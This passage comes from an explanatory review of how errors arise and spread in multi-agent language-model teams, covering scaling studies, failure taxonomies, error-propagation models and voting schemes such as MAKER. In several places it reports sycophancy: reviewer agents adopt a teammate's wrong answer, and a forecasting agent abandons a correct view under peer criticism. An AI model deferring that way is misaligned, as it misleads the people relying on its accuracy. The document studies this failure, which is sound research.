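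Kim and colleagues still call this their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's success rate remains significant after the correction. But that term is positive, so it shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well, not that teams help less on those tasks.

They also tested the rule more directly on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because each configuration had only 20 tasks and the comparison used the best of four teams. A team with a true success rate of 30% will typically score about 10 percentage points too high or too low on 20 tasks. If four such teams vary independently, the best will score about 40% on average, so it will usually seem to beat an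 equally good single agent.

Averaging the four teams' results avoids this problem. On average, teams did better than the single agent in six of the nine pairs where it scored below 45%, and worse in all seven where it scored 45% or more. The evidence that teams hurt strong agents is therefore better than the evidence that they help weak ones.

Luck in the single agent's score creates another bias. If an agent does badly by chance, its team will look more helpful than it is. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that this makes teams seem to help less as single agents do better, even when the true benefit stays the same. For example, if luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in single agents' scores, the apparent benefit of a team will fall by 0.2 points for every extra point of single-agent success.

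The threshold is also hard to separate from the structure of the tasks. Single agents did badly at finance, which is easy to divide, and fairly well at crafting, which is hard to divide, so either explanation fits both results. Terminal-Bench is a better test. Single agents scored well below 45% there, but centralised teams still did much worse than single agents.

### How well the formula predicts

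The full formula has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results that the researchers did not use to fit it. A simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with four benchmarks instead of six, gave a figure of 51%.

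Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reported that a predictive model picks the best structure for 87% of unseen tasks. In the enlarged study, the 87% refers to configurations held back from benchmarks whose other configurations were used to fit the model. Predicting these is considerably easier than predicting results on a new kind of task.

The researchers then tried three newer models on web research. The formula predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three, but it wasn't the best for any of them. The 45% rule did better. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and the best team improved on that by only 7%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 36% and 34% of the time alone, and the best team improved on each by about 40%.

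### Two measures of error amplification

The study's best-known figures are probably those for error amplification, which are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The first figure doesn't mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, although it is easy to read it that way.

Kim and colleagues measure amplification in two ways. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Trace-level amplification is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the records of runs. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are trace-level figures. The 17.2 is puzzling even as a trace-level figure, because it is for independent teams, whose agents don't coordinate, and the study records no coordination failures in those teams.

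Neither 17.2 nor 4.4 can be the ratio of a four-worker team's failure rate to a single agent's. Suppose each of *n* workers does one part of a task and makes an error with probability *p*, and any error spoils the result. The chance of at least one error is at most *np*, the sum of the workers' separate chances. If a single agent fails with probability *p*, the team fails at most *n* times as often, so the limit for a team of four is 4.

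Banu extends the bound to a team with a hub that checks the workers' results. If the hub catches a share *d* of the errors, each worker's chance of an uncaught error falls to *p*(1−*d*), and the team fails at most *n*(1−*d*) times as often as a single agent.

If the errors are independent, the exact chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*(1−*d*))^*n*. Suppose the travel company's three agents each make a mistake 10% of the time. Without any checking, 27.1% of trips go wrong, or 2.7 times the rate for one agent. With a reviewer who catches half the mistakes, 14.3% go wrong, or 1.4 times the one-agent rate.

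The bound assumes that workers are no more error-prone than a single agent. Poor handoffs could break this assumption and push the ratio above *n*. But a failure rate can't exceed 100%, and the single agents in the study failed 53.4% of the time on average. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. A ratio of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time.

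A hub's value depends on *d*, which depends on the information available to the hub. A reviewer who sees "hotel booked for 14 June" can't tell that the customer wanted the 21st without also seeing the customer's request. The bound doesn't account for the hub's own mistakes, which may reach every worker at once.

The study contains some evidence that checking helps. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in teams whose structure included some checking, and rose by 4.6% in independent teams. Kim and colleagues also sorted errors into types, building on an existing taxonomy. Centralised teams left out something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. But coordination failures were more common in hybrid teams, which communicate more, than in centralised ones (12.4% of cases compared with 1.8%).

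Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success in the regression, either alone (*p* = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (*p* = 0.33). A third term was significant and suggested that amplification does more harm where single agents already do well. These results don't settle how much the spread of errors matters, because the researchers used the same amplification figure for each structure on every benchmark. With only five values, the regression could not easily separate amplification from the other differences between structures.

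### Later tests

All nine models in the main study are now well behind the best available, so later tests matter. The most direct is by Yang and Shi, who applied the 45% rule to customer service in October 2026. They used six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a centralised team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted company policy.

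The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted all ten losses where the single agent was clearly above 45%. It predicted a gain in the two cases where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points.

Running out of budget accounted for about three quarters of the average loss, even though the team's limit was four times what a single agent needed in most conversations. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two low-scoring cases, one team matched the single agent's score but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower than the single agent.

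The adviser did not noticeably reduce harmful mistakes. Single agents made wrong changes to the records in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-5 mini, the orchestrator seldom asked for advice. With Gemini 3 Flash, it asked in almost every conversation, yet the number of conversations with wrong changes rose from 4 to 11. Having an adviser does little to raise *d* if the adviser can't reliably spot errors.

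A serious flaw in this team limits what the experiment can show about centralised teams in general. Only the database agent could see the descriptions of the tools, so the orchestrator had to guess the tools' names and the details each one needed. Of the orders to change records, the database agent carried out just 25% exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the descriptions, the share rose to 72% in a trial of 18 orders, but they did not repeat the main experiment.

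They tested whether the planning procedure itself was at fault by having one agent plan and review its own work in a similar way. In one of the low-scoring cases, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. In the other, it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 33% for the ordinary single agent and 19% for the team. The teams' lower success rates therefore seem to come from dividing the work, or from the information the orchestrator lacked because the work was divided.

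The result also depended somewhat on which model simulated the customer. In the case where the single agent was close to 45% and the team tied with it, a different customer model produced a 10-point gain for the team. No other comparison in the study showed a clear gain.

Other recent tests mostly favour single agents. Yang and Shi cite work by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and teams equal thinking budgets and found that a single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. In *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, a single agent helping to run a simulated Mars rover was faster and used less computation, with no significant difference in accuracy. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

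By contrast, a result from programming favors teams. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes verified programs by splitting the work into subgoals for several agents. Its developers tested whether extra model calls were better spent on one copy of the system or divided between two. With GPT-5, using all the calls on one copy of the team worked better than dividing them, up to about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked sequentially, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

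This shows that a team can make good use of a budget far larger than the one in the Google and MIT study, but it does not compare a team with a single agent on equal terms. Verification probably helps, because a proof checker is a reviewer with *d* close to 1 in the bound.

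## Tracing an error from agent to agent

A team's failure rate shows how often something went wrong, but not where the mistake entered or which agents could have stopped it. To find that out, researchers have to examine what each agent read and wrote in individual runs.

### Sorting failures in recorded runs

In 2025, researchers led by a group at UC Berkeley published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, grouped into three categories. Experts read records of complete runs, described what had gone wrong, and refined their definitions until different readers gave the same run the same labels. The researchers then checked a language model's labels against the experts' and used the model to label many more runs.

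System design failures include disobeying the task specification, for example when a booking agent with a $500 limit books a $700 hotel. Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification, as when the ledger agent receives "total 840" and guesses the currency. Verification failures include incorrect verification, for example when a reviewer approves a booking for the wrong week.

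*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents running on three newer models. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in half of the successful ones. These differences don't prove that better checking would have prevented the failures, because a run that ends with an approved wrong answer counts as a failure almost by definition.

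MAST is based on teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for agents that work for different principals and keep their information private. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but one may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

A label identifies the kind of mistake that occurred, but not how much of it each agent passed on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found any real evidence. MAST classifies this as inadequate checking. Deciding which stage to fix would also require knowing how each stage responded to the missing evidence.

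### Predicting how far an error spreads

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these responses directly in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly an error will affect the team's answer.

The measurements come from pairs of runs in which a team answers the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error, such as a changed date. Everything else stays the same. Another language model, the observer, compares what each agent read and wrote in the two runs. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance. The scores measure how much the inserted error changed the text, not whether the final answer is wrong, since even the normal run may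 contain mistakes.

REPA first describes how an agent's input comes together. The agent may read the source material, messages from other agents, or both, and any of these may carry the error. In the formula

*x*(in) = *A* *f*

*f* lists the changes in everything that reaches the agent, and the weights in *A* show how much each change affects the agent's overall input.

The next formula describes how the agent responds:

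*x*(out) = *M* *x*(in)

If the weight in *M* for factual errors is 0.5, the agent's output changes half as much as its input did. A weight above 1 means the agent amplifies the error. Other weights link different kinds of error, because a false fact in the input may lead the agent to invent an explanation for it. Yu and colleagues fitted *A* and *M* separately for each agent, typically from about 100 measurements. They allowed no negative weights, so in this model two errors can add up but not cancel out.

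To predict the effect on the team, REPA starts with the inserted error and goes through the agents in the order they work, using each agent's predicted output as part of the next one's input. If agents send work back and forth, each turn counts as a separate step, so the calculation always ends. The whole procedure fits into one formula:

*y* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*^2 + … + *W*^*L*)*M* *B* *z*

Here *z* is the inserted error, *B* describes how it reaches agents directly, and *M* now contains all the agents' responses. Each *W* carries the change across one more link and through the agent at the other end, *L* is the number of links in the longest path, and *C* picks out the final answer. The predicted change *y* is therefore the sum of the changes that arrive along every path. (*I* leaves a change as it is, which covers the case where the agent that received the error also writes the answer.)

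This example uses the three travel agents, invented numbers and a single kind of error. Suppose the booking agent reads a false hotel price on a web page, which changes its input by 0.8. It passes on 90% of the change. The ledger agent passes on 50% of the change it receives, because it can compare some prices with old invoices, and the email agent passes on 120%, because it elaborates on what it reads. The change is 0.72 after the booking agent, 0.36 after the ledger agent and 0.43 in the email. The chain passes on 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 54%, of the original error.

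Now suppose the email agent also reads the booking agent's message directly, and this message has half the weight of the ledger agent's. The change in the email agent's input rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.72, and the change in the email doubles to 0.86, because the error now has a path around the ledger agent. Halving the ledger agent's pass-on rate would reduce the final change by only a quarter. Halving the rate of either the booking agent or the email agent would halve it, because every path runs through both of them.

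### How good the predictions are

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. Each model ran six workflows: a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, rounds of feedback, and a mesh. The main tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

The researchers ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final answer and compared that ranking with the one REPA predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. REPA's correlation averaged 0.84 across the three models. A direct regression, which predicts the change in the answer from the inserted error without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

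The comparison probably favors REPA somewhat. For each team, the direct regression used one formula for all the places where the researchers inserted errors, so it could not distinguish errors given to one agent from errors given to all of them. REPA had this information, which strongly affects the result. The observer behind these scores also received information about the inserted error, but was instructed not to treat it as evidence.

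REPA is also much better at ranking workflows than at predicting their scores. On scores that run from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. REPA is accurate enough to pick the more fragile of two workflows, but not to predict how much damage a given error will do.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called ErrPropBench-10 to test whether the method works on other subjects. It has 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven settings cover single subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and three come from existing question sets, including HotpotQA. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. On DNA, REPA got both the order and the sizes right, with an average error of 0.02. On photosynthesis, it ranked conditions nearly as well (0.82), but its average error was 0.39.

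### Choosing which agent to repair

When one agent in a chain fails, the agents after it usually seem faulty too. If the booking agent returns nothing, the ledger agent has no cost to record and the email agent has no dates to confirm. The agent whose output has changed the most could easily be the wrong one to repair.

Yu and colleagues therefore used a related calculation that works backwards. They measured how much each agent's work had deteriorated compared with a normal run, subtracted the amount expected from deterioration in the agents before it, and chose the agent with the most left over. In a test with one disabled agent, this method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% when looking only at each agent's own change. The false alarm rate fell from 23% to 5%.

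In another test on the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers disabled one or two agents by replacing their instructions with an order to return only a placeholder. This cut the team's accuracy from 32% to 17%. Each repair method could then restore one agent's original instructions. Restoring the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to 31%, more than restoring a random agent, the last agent or the agent with the largest change.

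An agent that returns a placeholder is much easier to identify than one that confidently reports the wrong price. The method also needs a normal run of the same task for comparison. A company could produce one when testing a team of agents, but it will rarely have one for a live task that has just gone wrong.

The measurements can also help identify which agent should get extra information. Yu and colleagues retrieved relevant passages and gave them only to an agent chosen with REPA. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving the passages to every agent used far more tokens. Accuracy was then clearly higher with one of the three models, slightly higher with another, and slightly lower with the largest.

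### Why agents accept a colleague's answer

REPA measures how much of an error an agent passes on, but doesn't explain why the agent accepts the error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a pair of agents, where one drafts an answer and the other reviews it. The reviewer had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a description of a database. The researchers compared the reviewer's answers when it saw the draft and when it didn't, using five benchmarks and five models as the reviewer.

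The reviewer could answer correctly on its own in 2,667 cases, but after seeing the draft it answered 297 of these (11%) wrong. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. The 11% includes cases where the draft was correct, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers and found that in 77 the reviewer had adopted the specific wrong answer in the draft.

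One possible reason that agents act on bad messages they are free to ignore is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, expect sycophancy to produce false consensus, with the pressure to conform growing as more agents agree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case that fits this account, in which a forecasting agent gave up a correct minority view when its peers criticised it.

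Gong and colleagues' results suggest that deference to a teammate is not the main cause, at least when there are only two agents. When they labelled the draft "unverified tool output" or removed its source, reviewers followed it about as often. Explicitly telling reviewers to give priority to the evidence didn't help, and having them answer before they saw the draft didn't either.

The draft's conclusion had a large effect on the reviewer's accuracy. The researchers reversed the conclusion while keeping the cited evidence and the layout of the reasoning. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark that they tested, putting a wrong conclusion into a correct draft lowered the reviewer's accuracy, and putting a correct one into a wrong draft raised it. A plausible explanation is that evidence and conclusions both reach the agent as text in its prompt, but evidence still needs interpreting,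 so it is easiest for the agent to continue by treating the conclusion as a premise.

Hiding drafts from the reviewer works poorly as a general solution, because most drafts are useful. Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points, depending on the benchmark, but removing correct ones lowered it by 21 to 25 points. For a filter to break even, about 66% of the drafts it removed would have to be wrong on one benchmark and 94% on another. Telling the reviewer exactly where the error was helped more than a general warning, but that requires finding the error first.

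### When later agents correct errors

Agents also correct one another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored how poorly the claims were supported by reference facts and a language model's judgement.

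By this measure, errors shrank along the chain. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, and in chains of two it fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
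| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim wrongly changed or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrected and weakened claims together outnumber amplified errors by about seven to one. But factual accuracy fell slightly in the chains of three, from 78.9% to 76.9%, so the later agents were not simply replacing false statements with true ones. The scoring also favours short, safe answers, because a claim that matches none of the reference facts counts as unsupported even if it is true. An agent can therefore improve its score by leaving such a claim out.

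The order of the models is a bigger problem. The averages for each model show that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall in the score could therefore be due as much to the change of model as to correction by later agents.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.26 to 0.27, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.33 to 0.34. GPT-5.3 averaged a worse score, 0.42, at the start of a chain, so the earlier answers seem to have helped it when it came last. The gain doesn't depend entirely on other agents, because a single agent that revised its own answer improved from 0.42 to 0.37. The researchers also report that later rewriting increased hallucination in a chain that began with LLaMA, so adding a weaker agent at the end can undo some of the earlier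 work.

The REPA experiments give a clearer idea of when a team can still answer correctly despite an error. When Yu and colleagues gave false information to one agent, accuracy across the six workflows fell by an average of only 2 to 4 points, depending on the model. When they put it in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Part of the difference may be that the single agent had little influence on the answer. But agents are also much more likely to correct a false statement if at least one of them has an accurate source to compare it with. Gong and colleagues' reviewers had such a source and usually kept their correct answers, though far from always.

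### Copies that share a mistake

Agents can make the same error without reading the same false document or exchanging messages. Most teams use copies of one model, which saves money and maintenance, and copies tend to misread the same things. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure monoculture collapse. In their invented example, five agents check bank transactions for fraud, all using variants of one model. When criminals find wording that the model misclassifies, all five agents approve the transactions, and their agreement makes the system report high confidence.

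The effect on reliability can be large even if the agents share only some of their errors. Suppose three agents each make a mistake on 10% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of tasks. If half of each agent's mistakes come from a shared weakness, all three will be wrong on at least 5% of tasks, or at least 50 times as many. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent it reviews would miss all of those shared mistakes.

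Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but Reid and colleagues expect some to remain because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. They give no measured rates. After removing a wrong draft, Gong and colleagues had a different model answer in the reviewer's place, which raised accuracy by a further 11 to 24 points. A model from the same family helped about as much as one from another family. This offers a little evidence that a related model can catch many of the reviewer's mistakes, but it doesn't show that an identical copy could.

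Yu and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question either. All their agents used Qwen models, so it's unclear how much of the 16 to 27 point loss came from the false information itself and how much from having agents that were all likely to believe it. Voting among copies of one model has the same weakness, because it can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make.

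## Voting at every step of a million-step task

Voting can remove nearly all errors if copies of a model rarely make the same mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a November 2025 paper by researchers at the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, demonstrates this with MAKER, a system that completed a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks starts on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. Cognizant (2025) says that earlier reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. The experiment tests how long language models can follow a known procedure without making a mistake. The solution itself has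 no value, because a short computer program can produce it.

### How MAKER works

An ordinary program coordinates the work. For each move, it sends the model a fresh prompt containing the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. Meyerson and colleagues refer to each of these calls as an agent, although it uses no tools and does not run in a loop. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which the program puts into the prompt for the next move.

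The prompt also contains the strategy. The agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

Several agents answer separately for each move, and the program counts their answers as votes. Two answers count as the same only if the move and the resulting position match exactly. The program keeps calling new agents until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then adopts that answer.

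Before counting an answer, the program checks it for signs of confusion, which the researchers call red flags. It discards rather than repairs any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any whose position doesn't list each of the 20 disks exactly once. About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers.

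### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, each vote is independently right with probability *p* = 0.9, and an answer needs a lead of two votes to win. One way for the right answer to win is the sequence right, wrong, right, right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0729. Swapping every vote gives wrong, right, wrong, wrong, in which the wrong answer wins, with a probability of 0.0009.

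The winning sequence is 81 times as likely as its mirror image, and 81 is (0.9/0.1)^2. Every other pair of mirrored sequences has the same ratio, because the winner always finishes exactly two votes ahead and the remaining votes cancel out. The right answer is therefore 81 times as likely to win, which gives it a 98.8% chance. For any *p* and *k* the ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, so

P(right answer wins) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

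With several wrong answers the right one usually does better than this, because the votes against it are split. To find the chance of completing *s* steps without an error, raise the formula to the power *s*. For a million steps at 99% accuracy per vote, the results are:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
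| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead cuts the expected number of wrong steps by a factor of about 99. If *e* is the number of wrong steps that is acceptable on average, the required lead is roughly

*k* = ln(*s*/*e*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

rounded up to a whole number. The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, so a task has to become 99 times as long before it needs one more vote of lead. A lead of five would give a 90% chance of completing a billion steps without error. The extra computation is modest too, since reaching a lead of four takes an average of only 4.1 votes at this accuracy.

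Voting is affordable only if the steps are small. At 99% accuracy per move, an agent that wrote out 1,000 moves at once would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two matching correct answers would be extremely rare. By the researchers' formulas, voting on 1,000-move pieces of the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

### Choosing a model

Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a sample of moves, then used the formulas to find the lead and the budget it would need for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Their estimates for five of the models were:

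| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

A model's price per token was a poor guide to the total cost of the task. GPT-4.1 nano cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but it made so many mistakes that solving the whole puzzle with it would have cost 12 times as much. The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, but not enough to reduce the number of votes. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because the service that ran gpt-oss-20B was less reliable.

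At an error rate of 0.22%, GPT-4.1 mini would make about 2,300 wrong moves in the full puzzle without voting. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives a 99% chance of no wrong moves, so the perfect run was the expected result if the assumptions held.

### The move that took 18 votes

The formula assumes that all moves are equally difficult and that errors on the same move are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested independence by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. Each run should have contained about 22 errors, so this is good evidence that most errors don't repeat. But a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a few unusually hard moves among a million.

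The full run contained some correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the program accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones. Discarding the long and malformed answers reduced that number.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some agents read the third peg's list backwards. They thought its top disk was 14 when it was 2, so they moved disk 13 there. Some of them then wrote 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, which the program counted as two different answers. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers collected more votes. If agents had voted on the move alone, the wrong votes would have counted together and the vote would have been closer.

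### When one step is too hard

If an agent is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At *p* = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. A single step like this limits the chance of completing the whole task, however easy the other steps are.

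Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping. They supplied the strategy, gave each move to a fresh agent and used MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three. They compared this with taking a single answer per move and with their own method, LEAD. The table shows how often each approach solved the puzzle.

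| Model and *n* | Moves | Single answers | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting with GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the shorter 255-move one, which included positions that the model got wrong more than half the time. By contrast, on Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

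Most of the errors were copying mistakes. The agents wrote the board as a row of letters, and on the hardest moves they tended to drop or add a letter in a long run of identical ones. Each disk in Towers of Hanoi has its own number, which makes this mistake less likely.

Pushkin and Abbé did not include red flags in their version of voting, and consider it unclear whether red flags would catch systematic errors. They would probably catch this one, because a board with a missing checker is too short and a check like MAKER's disk count would reject it. The experiment is therefore a somewhat unfair test of MAKER. But a format check can't catch a mistake that looks normal, such as a valid booking for the wrong week.

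LEAD makes agents look ahead when they disagree about a move. It first collects separate votes and accepts the answer if they are unanimous. Otherwise, agents write out the next eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before, and the program discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. It then takes a vote on the current move using the remaining sequences. This helps because a model may get a move wrong when it starts from that position but right when it reaches it from an easier one. For o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as voting alone. It also fails if all the agents in the first vote agree on the same wrong answer.

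### Voters who agree on a mistake

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that a mixed group of voters would do better than copies of one model. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The two results may differ because models make different copying slips but share misconceptions about law.

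More voters can't overcome this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* voters who are right as

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*

where *r* is the average correlation between two voters. When *r* is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Otherwise it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*, which is the variance for 1/*r* independent voters. With a correlation of just 0.1, even a thousand voters are no better by this measure than ten independent ones.

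MAKER avoids one source of correlated errors by keeping its voters from communicating. Agents that debate can talk each other into a mistake. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions.

MAKER's voters all receive the same instructions, so an error in the strategy would mislead them all, and a wrong answer could quickly gain the lead it needs to win. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which most agents follow instructions that favour the same wrong answer. A minority who notice the error can't win a vote on finished answers. Accuracy improved substantially when the agents instead took turns writing a single chain of reasoning, because the minority could insert corrections before the answer was complete. Taking turns gives up the separation that keeps the errors of MAKER's voters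 independent, so the better method depends on whether random errors or a shared one is the bigger danger.

### Tasks without a fixed list of steps

MAKER gave its agents predefined steps and a method for choosing the right move at each one. In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether agents could find the steps themselves on multiplication problems, which still have one exact answer. Some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

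Many tasks don't have a single correct answer that agents can match word for word. Two correct programs may share hardly any lines, so an exact match would count them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on short programming problems and by half a point on choosing function calls. Its own method runs the code to see whether it works, which doesn't require two agents to write the same thing.

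Another solution is to group answers by meaning. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting and voting to financial documents, contracts and the routing of customer requests. Several different models carry out each small task, and software picks the largest group of similar answers. When the vote is close, the system asks more agents. Patel and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Lyzr, report 3.4 errors per million actions, 14,700 times fewer than a single agent that errs 5% of the time.

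That figure needs caution because the reliability proof assumes that errors are independent and that agents who are wrong seldom give the same wrong answer. The opposite happened with Colombian law. Grouping adds another risk, because two booking requests that differ only in the date are very similar texts, and the software might group them together.

Other systems vote less often. In *GitSwarm* (2026), agents working on programming tasks spend much of their budget building, repairing and combining programs, then vote on whole candidates, with a burst of votes near the end. This suits open-ended work better, but it loses MAKER's main advantage of catching an error before the next step builds on it.

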